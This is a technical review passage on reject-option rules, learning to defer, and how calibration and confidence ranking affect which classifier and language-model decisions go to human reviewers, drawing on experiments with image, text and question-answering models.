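The oldest rule of this kind comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the recognition system with the lowest expected loss. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer. The expected loss from accepting an answer is then 1 minus its confidence, so the system should reject the answer when its confidence is below 1 − c.

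*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the example of an answer with a 0.30 chance of a fault, which should go to a reviewer if the review costs 20% of the loss from a fault, but not if it costs 40%. This follows from the value-of-review formula with a = 1, b = 0 and L = 1.

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they rarely are in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the probabilities can make the rule suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The simplest version of Chow's rule also assumes that every rejection costs the same, though *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost that can vary from case to case.

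Miscalibration changes the decision only when it moves a case across the threshold, so the probabilities need not be exact everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if c is 0.2, the system accepts an answer whether its probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

When a missed problem and a false alarm have different costs, the rule needs two thresholds on the probability of a problem. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives them, assuming that scores are calibrated and reviewers make no errors. The lower threshold is the ratio of the cost of review to the cost of a miss, and the upper threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of review to the cost of a false alarm. People review the cases in between.

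In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) applied such costs to a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert review at 1, and describe the ratio as illustrative. With a perfect reviewer, these costs justify a review when the predicted chance of warm water is between 1% and about 67%. An expert should therefore check a "safe" prediction when the chance of warm water is 2%, even though the model is 98% confident, while a "warm" prediction made with only 70% confidence can stand.

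They also trained a second model to estimate the first one's chance of error from six kinds of signal. On 1,208 test days, it ranked errors better than plain confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, and had a slightly better Brier score. But its cost was higher, at 0.567 a day against 0.416 for Chow's rule, and it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. The threshold for "safe" predictions required the model to distinguish risks just below 1% from risks just above it, but its 1,195 training days contained only about 100 errors.

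This result may not carry over to other models. The learned estimator beat Chow's rule on six of 12 other prediction models and lost on the rest.

### When the order is enough

If a, b, L and c are the same for every case, V increases steadily with p. A reviewer with a fixed number of reviews then needs to know only how the cases rank by p, as long as the lowest-ranked case they review is still worth opening.

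When the stakes are unequal, the size of p matters too. Suppose Y's 3% risk is reported as 0.1%. The reviewer computes a value of about −$97 and skips the claim, although reviewing it is worth $138. If X's 40% risk is reported as 30%, the computed value is $7.80 and the reviewer still opens X. The 10-point error in X's reported risk would add more than three times as much to ECE as the 2.9-point error in Y's, but only the error in Y's changes the reviewer's decision.

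A system can be well calibrated over all cases and still understate the risk of error on the expensive ones. Suppose it decides 1,000 claims, each with a confidence of 0.97, and gets 30 wrong. If 10 of the errors are among 100 large claims and 20 are among 900 small ones, the system is perfectly calibrated overall, but its error rate on large claims is 10% instead of 3%. When some errors cost more than others, the operator should therefore check calibration separately for the expensive cases.

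The operator also needs accurate probabilities to set a standing threshold, decide how many reviewers to hire, or estimate how many errors remain in the unreviewed cases. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) shows how to calculate the error rate from how the share of rejected cases changes with the threshold. The calculation works without knowing the correct answers, but only if the probabilities are accurate.

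One review queue can be much more useful than another with the same number of errors. *Risk Is Not Review Value* scores each answer by multiplying the chance of error, ease of repair and impact, then dividing by the cost of review. In a test with 720 answers, half of them wrong, and time for 144 reviews, ranking by risk alone and ranking by this score each left about 60% of the wrong answers unread. But the queue ranked by risk contained about 43 repairable errors, compared with about 102 in the queue ranked by the score.

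The size of this difference depends on the design of the test, because the researchers planted the errors and decided which types were repairable. Their score also leaves out b, the chance of spoiling a correct answer. The more serious types of error were mostly hard to repair, so the queue with more repairable errors left more of the serious ones unread.

### Learning when to hand over a decision

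A system can also be trained to take the reviewer's strengths into account. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) called this learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. Their model either makes a prediction or passes the case to an outside decision-maker, and it is trained to minimize the pair's combined errors. They proved that the older approach, which applies a fixed penalty whenever the model declines to predict, is the special case where the decision-maker does equally well on every case.

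They give the example of a model that is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment. A system that selected cases by confidence alone would send those to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should make the prediction even though its confidence is low.

The researchers tested this on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using a second model as the decision-maker. It had information that the first model lacked, but they reversed 30% of its predictions for defendants younger than average and for male patients, which made it less accurate overall than the first model. The model that had learned to defer sent the decision-maker fewer cases from these groups. On the defendants' data it was more accurate than the rejecting model at every rate of deferral, and the best combinations of model and decision-maker beat either alone. Thresholds on the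 model's own score could not have achieved this, because that score contains no information about who will judge the case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when all errors are equally serious and deferral carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. The value-of-review formula gives the same result. Review changes the probability of a correct decision from 1 − p to p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b), a difference of p·a − (1 − p)·b.

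One way to apply the rule is to estimate the two chances separately and compare them. But this trains the classifier on all cases, and Mozannar and Sontag point out that a limited classifier then uses some of its capacity on cases the expert would handle anyway. They instead gave the classifier an extra output for "defer" and trained it to classify and defer at the same time.

One test simulated an expert by drawing from real people's labels for CIFAR-10 photographs. This expert was right 95.2% of the time overall, 91.0% for cats and 97.8% for horses. Joint training reached 96.3% accuracy, and comparing separate estimates reached 95.1%. But joint training deferred about 48% of the images to the expert, while the other method deferred about 21%, so the test doesn't establish which would do better with the same amount of the expert's time. On a collection of tweets, also with a simulated expert,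 the two methods' accuracy differed by only about half a percentage point.

### Comparing doctors' errors with a model's

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), Raghu, Blumer and colleagues compared human and model error case by case, using photographs of the back of the eye. The task was to decide whether a person with diabetes had eye damage serious enough to need a specialist. They trained a neural network on doctors' grades and tested it on images that many doctors had graded independently. A group of doctors had also discussed each test image and agreed on a final grade, which served as the correct answer.

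Two smaller networks estimated the chance that a doctor would misjudge each image and the chance that the main network would. The triage score was the first estimate minus the second. The main network alone handled the images with the highest scores, and the researchers divided the available doctors' grades equally among the rest. Because the automated images took none of the doctors' time, each remaining image could get more than one grade, and the majority decided the result.

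The doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the network about 4%. With the best division of the work between them, the error rate was about 3.5%. Doctors were more accurate than the network on only 5% of the images, and part of the gain came from the extra opinions on difficult cases. The researchers found the best division by trying different shares on the test images, so 3.5% may be slightly optimistic.

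A simpler score based only on the network's uncertainty also did better than either the doctors or the network alone, but by a smaller margin. Using this score, 35% of the images could be set aside as a group on which the network made no errors, compared with 44% using the two error estimates. The advantage of the error estimates was less clear on a second set of images, where they did no better than the uncertainty score at finding an error-free group.

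Ranking the images by the actual difference in error gave much better results than ranking by the estimates, so the predictions of who would be wrong left considerable room for improvement. One weakness is that the network for predicting doctors' errors learned from disagreements between doctors, so it would predict few errors on images that doctors consistently misread.

The study needed calibration to compare the network's chance of error with a doctor's, because the two probabilities had to be on the same scale and the network's raw outputs were poorly calibrated. Diagnosis did not require calibration, because the researchers set the network's threshold to refer as many patients as the doctors did, so the network only had to rank the images.

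Raghu and colleagues converted the network's ranking into error probabilities. They drew one doctor's grade at random for each image, counted the referrals, and had the network refer the same number of images from the top of its ranking. They repeated this 2,000 times and recorded how often the network was wrong on each image.

### A design with calibrated scores and faultless reviewers

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) offers a method for choosing two thresholds on s, the system's probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". People review the cases that fall between them. The method assumes that s is calibrated, that reviewers are always right and that every review costs the same. If the aim is to make as many correct decisions as possible, the gain from a review is the smaller of s and 1 − s. With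 a fixed budget, people should therefore review the cases where s is closest to 0.5.

(The objective printed in the paper counts only correct "yes" decisions. Taken literally, the best policy would be to answer "yes" to everything and review nothing. A footnote allows the count to include correct "no" decisions, which is what the advice about 0.5 requires.)

The best cases to review change if the aim is a high F1 score. F1 combines the share of "yes" decisions that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases found. The best cutoff for F1 is half the highest attainable F1, so it is never above 0.5, and the scores of the most useful cases to review need not be centred on 0.5. In a simulation with 10,000 cases and scores mostly near 0 or 1, reviewing 20% of the cases gave an F1 of at most about 0.93.

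Muric and Minton also applied the method to their own system for deciding whether two records describe the same thing. They had no correct answers for these pairs of records, so they calculated the F1 from the system's scores, assuming that the scores were calibrated. They report an F1 above 0.985 with less than 3% of the pairs going to review. They acknowledge that this demonstrates the procedure but does not test its accuracy.

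If the scores were as overconfident as Scorer C's in the earlier example, the same calculation would predict about 11 errors among the 900 decisions left after 100 reviews, but there would be 58. The operator would then greatly underestimate the benefit of paying for more reviews.

Muric and Minton call the extension to fallible reviewers straightforward, which is true if a and b are known and the same for every case. The cases closest to 0.5 still come first, but reviewing any case with a chance of error below b/(a + b) makes the result worse, even if the review is free. If reviewers do worse on the cases the system finds hard, the best order of review can also change. Claim Z has a probability of exactly 0.5, so the framework would send it to a reviewer first, even though that reviewer would be more likely to spoil a correct decision than to fix a wrong one.

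## Experiments with image and text classifiers

Sending the least confident decisions to a reviewer helps only if they include many of the errors and the reviewer fixes more errors than they introduce. Most experiments with classifiers test only the first condition. They use benchmarks, which are collections of images or texts with known labels, so researchers can rank a system's decisions by confidence and see where the errors fall in the ranking.

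### Training methods that improved calibration and worsened the order

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, asked whether methods that calibrate image classifiers also make it easier to detect their errors. They trained four kinds of network on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, with three runs each, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They compared ordinary training with five methods that reduce overconfidence during training:

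- Label smoothing sets the target for the right class slightly below 1.
- Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion.
- Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence.
- CS-KD pushes the network to give similar outputs for images of the same class.
- The L1 penalty discourages large logits.

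The methods improved calibration. For ResNet110, a deep network, on CIFAR-10, mixup reduced the ECE from 0.041 to 0.030, and focal loss reduced it to 0.016. But none of them improved the AUROC.

| Training of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 | AUROC | Errors caught when 5% of correct predictions go to review |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 55% |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 54% |
| L1 penalty | 0.872 | 54% |
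| Mixup | 0.869 | 59% |
| CS-KD | 0.859 | 56% |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 55% |

On CIFAR-10, all five methods gave a lower average AUROC than ordinary training for all four networks, although the 0.001 drop with focal loss is well within the variation between runs. The drops on CIFAR-100 were smaller. For example, label smoothing lowered ResNet110's AUROC from 0.850 to 0.829. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern on ImageNet.

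Their explanation is that these methods lower confidence on both easy and hard images, which erases information about which images were hard. Suppose an ordinary network assigns confidence 0.999 to a correct prediction and 0.97 to a wrong one. If training pulls both down to about 0.90, small accidental differences may determine which ranks lower. A strictly increasing recalibration after training could not do this because it keeps every pair in order, whereas training can move each case by a different amount. The network can still be calibrated when correct and wrong predictions are mixed together at 0.90, as long as 90% of them are correct.

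As further evidence, Zhu and colleagues show that mixup and label smoothing reduced the ECE over all images but raised it over correctly classified images. Accuracy among correct predictions is always 1, so their ECE is 1 minus their average confidence. The rise therefore shows only that the network became less confident in its correct predictions, which would also happen if every score fell and the order stayed the same. The AUROC figures are stronger evidence because they show that the order got worse.

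How much worse the calibration methods perform depends on the review budget, and Zhu and colleagues' results are more favorable to these methods than their conclusion is. The last column of the table uses a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions without review. About 6% of the network's predictions were wrong, so this threshold sends roughly 8% of the images to review. At that budget, label smoothing caught as many errors as ordinary training, despite an AUROC almost 0.09 lower. Mixup caught more errors than ordinary training on all four networks, by 0.3 to 4.8 percentage points, although each figure averages only three runs.

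Label smoothing worsened the ranking of the errors that would be missed by reviewing only the least confident 8% of images. We can estimate roughly where those errors ranked from the AUROC and the share of errors caught. With ordinary training, they had lower confidence than about 79–86% of the correct predictions, on average. With label smoothing, this fell to 60–66%, not far above the 50% expected from a random order. A reviewer with time for 8% of the images would catch about as many errors with either kind of training, but one with time for 20% or 30% would probably catch fewer with label smoothing.

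Calibration and order can also improve together. Zhu and colleagues combined two techniques that steer training toward parameters that can change slightly with little effect on performance. One averages the parameters over the later part of training, and the other perturbs them during training. On CIFAR-10, the combination raised ResNet110's AUROC to 0.938, reduced its ECE to 0.005 and caught 60.5% of the errors at the same threshold. It also made the network slightly more accurate.

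In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues extended the work to methods for recognizing inputs from classes absent from the network's training data. They found that many of these methods also made the network's errors harder to detect. The paper is a longer version of the group's earlier study, so it isn't an independent replication.

### The conflict over temperature scaling

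Zhu and colleagues also tested temperature scaling. When they chose the temperature T on held-out images, error detection got slightly worse. Even when they chose the best T using the test images, the gain was negligible. Rabanser and Papernot later found that temperature scaling had almost no effect on the order of predictions by confidence on CIFAR-100.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, instead found that temperature scaling usually raised the AUROC and usually improved the ECE across 523 published networks. Unlike the training methods, temperature scaling doesn't change the network's decisions, so greater accuracy can't explain the gain in AUROC.

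Both results are possible because temperature scaling can change the order when there are more than two possible answers, and on ImageNet the top answer has 999 rivals. Take two images:

- The first has one close rival, 1 logit behind the top answer, and 998 distant ones, 12 behind.
- The second has its closest rival 4 logits behind and the other 998 rivals 7 behind.

At T = 1, the confidences are 0.728 for the first image and 0.519 for the second. The second is lower because 998 individually unlikely classes together receive almost half of the probability. At T = 0.5, the confidences are 0.881 and 0.999. The unlikely classes now receive almost no probability, and the first image has the lower confidence because one other class scores close to its top class.

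The arithmetic doesn't determine which order is better, but it suggests why the studies disagree. Lowering T raises confidence, which is the right correction for an underconfident network, and many ImageNet networks are underconfident. In *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) found underconfidence in nine of the 13 they measured, including most of the recent designs. The networks in Zhu and colleagues' main experiments had only 10 or 100 classes and were overconfident, so they needed a higher T. If lowering T on a network with many classes removes noise contributed by hundreds of irrelevant answers, temperature scaling would help on ImageNet and do little on CIFAR. Researchers could test this conjecture by trying values of T above and below 1 on the same networks and checking which errors move in the order.

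Ao and colleagues dispute Zhu and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that calibration can help detect errors in some tasks if the method treats overconfident and underconfident classes differently. Their method starts with a single temperature T, then raises it for overconfident classes and lowers it for underconfident ones. For an EfficientNet on ImageNet, ordinary temperature scaling barely changed the ECE, from 0.145 to 0.144, but separate temperatures reduced it to 0.014. For DistilBERT, a small text classifier that labelled emotions in tweets, the ECE fell from 0.157 to 0.065 with one temperature and to 0.043 with separate ones.

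They also report better risk–coverage curves. This is consistent with the mathematics, because a correction that differs between classes can change how cases from different classes rank against each other. But their method divides each class's logit by that class's own temperature, which can also change the classifier's decision. The better curves may therefore come partly from different decisions.

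In Galil and colleagues' wider comparison, calibration was a poor guide to the order. Larger networks had worse calibration and a better AUROC in the DLA family, but better calibration and a worse AUROC in the XCiT family. Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, improved both measures more than the other training methods they compared.

Overall accuracy was also a poor guide to which network to use with human review. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate on ImageNet than ViT-B/32-SAM, but no threshold could bring its accuracy on the accepted images above 95%, because it made too many of its errors with high confidence. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. An operator who needs 95% accuracy on the unreviewed images, and can review just over half of all images, would do better with the less accurate network.

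### Choosing a measure of error detection

The disagreement is harder to settle because researchers measure different things. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2022) describes four separate fields working on the same problem, each with its own measures and methods for comparison, and argues that researchers who aim to detect failures should test failure detection explicitly.

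Many of them do so with the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), the average error rate among accepted decisions over all levels of coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this average gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. It proposes dividing the number of accepted errors by all decisions rather than by accepted decisions alone. If a reviewer using Scorer B from the earlier example opens 100 of 1,000 cases and 58 errors remain among the other 900, the usual error rate is 58/900, or 6.4%, and the proposed rate is 58/1,000, or 5.8%.

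The two figures are close at this budget, but the averages can differ a lot. Let t be the share of decisions ranked at or above a given error. In a long list, the error's contribution is proportional to ln(1/t) in the AURC and to 1 − t in the new measure, the AUGRC. An error 1% of the way down from the most confident decision counts 6.6 times as much as an error halfway down in the AURC, but only about twice as much in the AUGRC. A reviewer who checks only the least confident tenth of the list misses both errors, and they are equally harmful if the stakes are equal.

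When each decision is simply right or wrong, the AUGRC depends only on the accuracy a and the AUROC:

AUGRC = a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC) + (1 − a)²/2

Scorer A gets 0.050 and Scorer B gets 0.018, where lower is better. A perfect order would get 0.005, which is the second term. Calibration doesn't affect the result, so Scorer C, which is badly calibrated but ranks items in the same order as Scorer B, also gets 0.018.

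Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets. On five of the six, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed which scores ranked highest. The choice of metric also affects how harmful label smoothing appears. In Zhu and colleagues' test of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, label smoothing multiplied the AURC by about 2.5. The AUGRC, calculated from the AUROC and the error rate that their figures imply, rises by a factor of only about 1.7.

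The AUGRC still averages over all budgets, so it doesn't replace a count of the errors caught at a known budget. It ranks Scorer B ahead of Scorer D (0.030), although D is the better choice for a budget of 100 reviews.

### Adding information after calibration

If recalibrating the confidence doesn't improve the order, other information about the case might. Tae and Lee (2026), in *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection*, used the classifier's own answer, which is always available. They worked with systems that judge how well a web page, product or passage matches a search.

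Suppose a shopping site's classifier labels products as exact matches or substitutes, and 300 of its decisions have a calibrated confidence of 0.80. If the classifier is right on 90% of the 200 exact matches and 60% of the 100 substitutes, it is right on 80% overall, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated. A reviewer with time for 100 of these cases would find an average of 20 errors by choosing at random and 40 by reviewing the substitutes.

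Tae and Lee's method learns these differences from past decisions. For each possible answer k, it fits a curve Tₖ(c) that converts a calibrated confidence c into an estimated chance of being correct. No curve falls as c rises, so the method can reverse the order of two cases only if their answers differ. The system then ranks its decisions by Tₖ(c) but keeps its answers and original probabilities. Accuracy and ECE therefore can't change, and any gain must come from the new order.

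The researchers tested the method on six collections, covering product search, web search, question answering and scientific papers, with several calibration methods. They report broad reductions in the AURC. When the systems passed a fixed number of decisions to a fallback, the remaining decisions were more accurate on average. However, on a measure focused on finding errors, the gains appeared mainly in collections where answers with the same confidence differed in reliability.

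They also tested a single curve for all answers, and found that most of the gain came from treating the answers separately. This is expected mathematically, since one rising curve can't change how cases are ranked by confidence. The benefit therefore depends on having enough checked examples of each answer, because a curve for a rare answer may mostly reflect chance.

Calibration can help when it corrects differences between groups. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) studies a related task, finding wrong labels in training data. The usual detectors train a model on the data and give each example a trust score. The researchers added a step to calibrate the model, partly to make scores comparable between common and rare classes, and found consistent improvements with several detectors and data sets. Calibrating on more than about 100 examples brought diminishing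 returns. The detectors rank training labels, not a classifier's decisions, so this isn't a test of Zhu and colleagues' claim.

### What a second opinion did to the doubtful cases

All of these experiments end with a ranking of the cases. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026) also got a second opinion on the doubtful cases and counted how many errors it corrected and how many it introduced.

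The researchers' classifiers label a news article as negative, neutral or positive toward a particular person or organization. One of the test collections, SentiCoref, has 2,155 such decisions about Slovenian news. The first classifier was an encoder, a language model that labels text instead of writing it. To estimate its confidence, the researchers trained three copies, ran each ten times with random parts switched off, and averaged the 30 results.

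The classifier was wrong more often when its confidence was low. It was wrong in 20% of all cases, and in 42% (90 of 216) of the least confident tenth. It was also fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.033 or 0.060 depending on whether it could see the name of the person or organization.

The researchers then got second opinions on the same 216 cases from two models. One was another encoder, whose answer either replaced the first classifier's or was averaged with it. The other was Gemma 3 27B, a general language model, which received the article along with the first classifier's answer, probabilities and uncertainty scores. The researchers measured the results with Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three sentiments, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

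| Second opinion | Errors repaired (of 90) | Correct decisions spoiled (of 126) | Change in Macro-F1 | Error rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second encoder replaces the first | 24 | 59 | −3.30 | 64% |
| Average of both encoders | 20 | 42 | −2.52 | 60% |
| Gemma, name hidden | 8 | 17 | +0.09 | 60% |
| Gemma, name shown | 11 | 9 | +0.90 | 37% |
| Perfect correction | 90 | 0 | +9.14 | 0% |

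The last column applies the value-of-review formula with a review cost of zero and equal losses for all errors. The second encoder corrected 27% of the errors it reviewed and spoiled 47% of the correct decisions. If those rates held, it would correct more decisions than it spoiled only in a queue where at least 64% of the decisions were wrong. The error rate in this queue was twice that of the whole collection, but still far below 64%.

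Gemma with the name shown was the only second opinion that corrected more decisions than it made wrong, with a net gain of two out of 2,155. The 95% interval for its change in Macro-F1 runs from −0.28 to +2.31, so it may have made no difference or slightly lowered the score. Perfect correction would have added ten times as much as the best second opinion.

With the name hidden, Gemma corrected eight decisions but introduced 17 new errors, a net increase of nine, yet Macro-F1 rose slightly. The eight corrected cases were all negative or positive, which are rare in this collection, and 16 of the 17 new errors were on neutral cases, which are common. Macro-F1 gives the three sentiments equal weight, so correcting a case in a rare class affects the score more. Whether this review was worthwhile therefore depends on how much the operator cares about each kind of error.

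A model's performance alone was a poor guide to its value as a reviewer. When the models classified every case without access to the first classifier's answer, Gemma scored 10.7 points below the first classifier and the second encoder scored 6.4 points below. On the doubtful cases, however, the second encoder turned 59 correct decisions into errors, while Gemma did so with nine. Gemma's access to the first answer may have made it less likely to change that answer, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect because the two models differ in many other ways.

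The same approach worked better on other collections. On NewsMTSC, which contains English political news, 45% of the least confident tenth of decisions were wrong, much the same as in SentiCoref. Averaging two encoders on NewsMTSC corrected 25 errors and spoiled 12 correct decisions, adding 1.51 points. Averaging also helped on both parts of AspectBench, a larger collection of South Slavic news. Because the error rates in the queue were so similar, they can't explain why averaging helped on NewsMTSC and harmed SentiCoref. The collections differ in language, text length, the encoders used and how people labelled the articles, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

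Extending the queue past the least confident 10% of decisions brought little further gain. Over 18 comparisons of collections and prompts, many of which share cases, Gemma corrected an average of 6.2 more errors than it introduced in that first 10%. In the next 10%, it introduced 1.7 more than it corrected. On SentiCoref, however, Gemma with the name shown did better on the least confident 30%, where it added 4.15 points.

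But the researchers could see this only after looking at the test labels. When they used separate development data to choose among 80 combinations of uncertainty score, queue size and second opinion, they selected a second opinion from Gemma, with the name hidden, on 30% of the cases. This added 1.02 points, again with an interval that includes zero. An operator has to choose in advance, so 1.02 is the more realistic figure.

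All the second opinions in the study came from a model, and the researchers say a stronger study should include human review. A trained reader of Slovenian might correct far more than 11 of the 90 errors, or might disagree with the official labels on some articles.

### Benchmarks as a guide to review

Benchmarks are well suited to comparing confidence scores because every case has a label, so a researcher can simulate any review budget and count the errors each ranking would send to a reviewer. This count gives only an upper limit on the benefit of review, because it assumes that the reviewer corrects every error in the queue and introduces none. On SentiCoref that limit was 9.14 points, and the confidence scores did not show how much of it a second opinion would achieve.

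To estimate the actual benefit of review, researchers need answers from the intended reviewers on the same cases, including those the system got right. The eye-image study by Raghu and colleagues had such answers because several doctors had graded each image. Most benchmarks provide only one label per case, and some of those labels are wrong. A confident "error" may therefore be a correct decision with a wrong label, and a reviewer who rightly left it unchanged would be marked wrong.

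Benchmarks also usually treat all errors as equally serious and all reviews as equally quick, but the value of a review depends on how serious the error would be and how long the review takes. Their test cases tend to resemble the training data more closely than the cases a system handles in use do. When Zhu and colleagues tested the ordinary ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other corruptions, its AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.795.

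## Experiments with language models answering questions

Unlike an image classifier, which computes a probability for every class, a language model computes probabilities only for the next word or piece of a word. Researchers therefore have to construct a confidence score for the whole answer.

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities it assigns to words. For a multiple-choice question, they can use the probability of the chosen option. For a free answer, they can ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability of "yes". *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) divides this by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so that other words don't affect the score. Researchers can also ask the model to state a percentage, which works even when they can't see its word probabilities. Or they can ask the same question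 several times and count how often the answers agree, but a model that repeats the same mistake gets a high score. Repeating the question also takes a lot of computation for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) leaves this method out of its comparison for that reason. Researchers can also train a separate predictor on answers they have already marked, using the text of each answer or the model's internal activity.

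### What an AUROC of 0.71 means for a reviewer

Yona and colleagues reported in May 2026 that AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.85 in published studies of factual questions. One method, which groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how much they vary, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. The best result for GPT-4 on medical questions was also 0.79, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. These models are old, so the range may not apply to current ones.

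The simulation in which cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% loses 52% of the correct answers does not use a language model. It draws 25,000 confidence scores from two overlapping distributions, whose shapes were chosen to resemble a published confidence profile. Scores for correct answers follow a Beta(1.8, 1) distribution, which has more weight near 1, and scores for wrong answers follow a Beta(1, 1.3) distribution, which has more weight near 0. Isotonic regression then makes the scores almost perfectly calibrated, so any remaining difficulty comes from the overlap between the distributions.

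The result follows from the two distributions. If the model withholds every answer with a raw score below t, it keeps 1 − t^1.8 of its correct answers and (1 − t)^1.3 of its wrong ones. To reduce the errors from 25% to 5%, it can keep only a fifth of the wrong answers, which requires a t of about 0.71. It then loses 54% of the correct answers, close to the 52% in the simulated sample.

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model no longer answers. Of the answers it still gives, about 12% are wrong. With these distributions, reducing that to 5% would require withholding about 97% of the correct answers. The 97% depends heavily on the shape of the distributions near 1, where a real model could do much better or worse.

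An operator could send the doubtful answers to a reviewer instead of withholding them. To leave errors in only 5% of all answers, the reviewer would have to check about 59% of the answers, and two-thirds of those would already be correct. If the reviewer could check only the least confident 10%, 61% of those answers would be wrong, but they would account for only 24% of all errors.

Fewer correct answers are lost when a model discriminates better between correct and incorrect ones. Yona and colleagues put the loss at about 28% for an AUROC of 0.85, and below 5% only from 0.95 upward. They conjecture that models may lack the information to separate true answers from false ones much better than they do now. Others argue that models do represent the truth internally and that researchers need better ways to extract it. Yona and colleagues agree that such methods are worth looking for but doubt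 that they will work for the whole range of rare facts.

### Good ranking with poor calibration

In March 2026, Xie and colleagues measured both properties in five open models on seven tasks, including trivia, school mathematics and sorting news by topic. They used word probabilities for the tasks with fixed options and the probability of "yes" for the others. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

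| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.4% | 0.810 | 0.116 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.1% | 0.749 | 0.256 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 0.786 | 0.159 |
| GLM-4 9B | 77.3% | 0.792 | 0.111 |

On trivia questions without any supporting text, Qwen3 4B was right only 54% of the time and had an ECE of 0.255. But its AUROC was 0.829, near the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found. Like Scorer C, it gave badly calibrated confidence scores that still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

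The models' confidence bunched near 0 and 1, which Xie and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning, usually the last stage of training. Ordinary training on text tends to produce realistic probabilities because it rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for producing high-scoring answers, and after enough updates, even a slight advantage can push an answer's probability toward 1.

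They tested this explanation by training Qwen3 4B further on correct examples, many of them written by the model itself. Its average AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879 and its ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, so ranking and calibration improved together, as they did for some of the image classifiers. The gain may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks, because the training data covered the same seven tasks and included practice at judging answers. Further reinforcement learning made the model's confidence less reliable.

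Xie and colleagues also used confidence to decide when a model should look up supporting documents for a trivia question. Looking them up for 58% of the questions achieved 95% of the possible gain in accuracy, while choosing the same number of questions at random would achieve roughly 58% of it. This resembles triage for human review, but with a search engine in place of the reviewer, and the experiment measured improvement in answers rather than errors found.

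### Stated percentages before and after answering

In *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings*, Kale (2026) asked the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to answer a question correctly. The models gave one percentage before attempting the question and another after seeing their own answer. The table gives the results for Sonnet 4.6.

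| Questions | ECE before | AUROC before | ECE after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.071 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.703 |
| Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.500 | 0.108 | 0.791 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.767 | 0.472 | 0.695 |

Sonnet 4.6's confidence before answering was much better calibrated on trivia than on logic puzzles, but it separated right answers from wrong ones better on logic puzzles, though the 95% intervals for the two AUROCs barely overlap. Someone who used ECE alone to decide where to rely on the model's confidence would pick trivia, where it is less useful for choosing which answers to check.

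In mathematics, the percentages Sonnet 4.6 gave before attempting a question were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but those it gave afterwards had an AUROC of 0.791. On the logic puzzles, both measures got worse after the attempt. On trivia, GPT-5.4's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.606 even after it had answered, which is below the range Yona and colleagues report for older models. Stated percentages may therefore be a weaker guide than word probabilities, but the comparison is inconclusive because the studies used different models and questions.

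Two annotators also sorted 200 wrong answers by cause. Answers with invented facts had the highest average confidence, at 84% before the attempt and 76% after it, and answers with faulty reasoning had the lowest. A reviewer who starts with the least confident answers would therefore tend to find faulty reasoning first and invented facts last. If invented facts do more harm, that reviewer is most likely to leave the most harmful errors unread.

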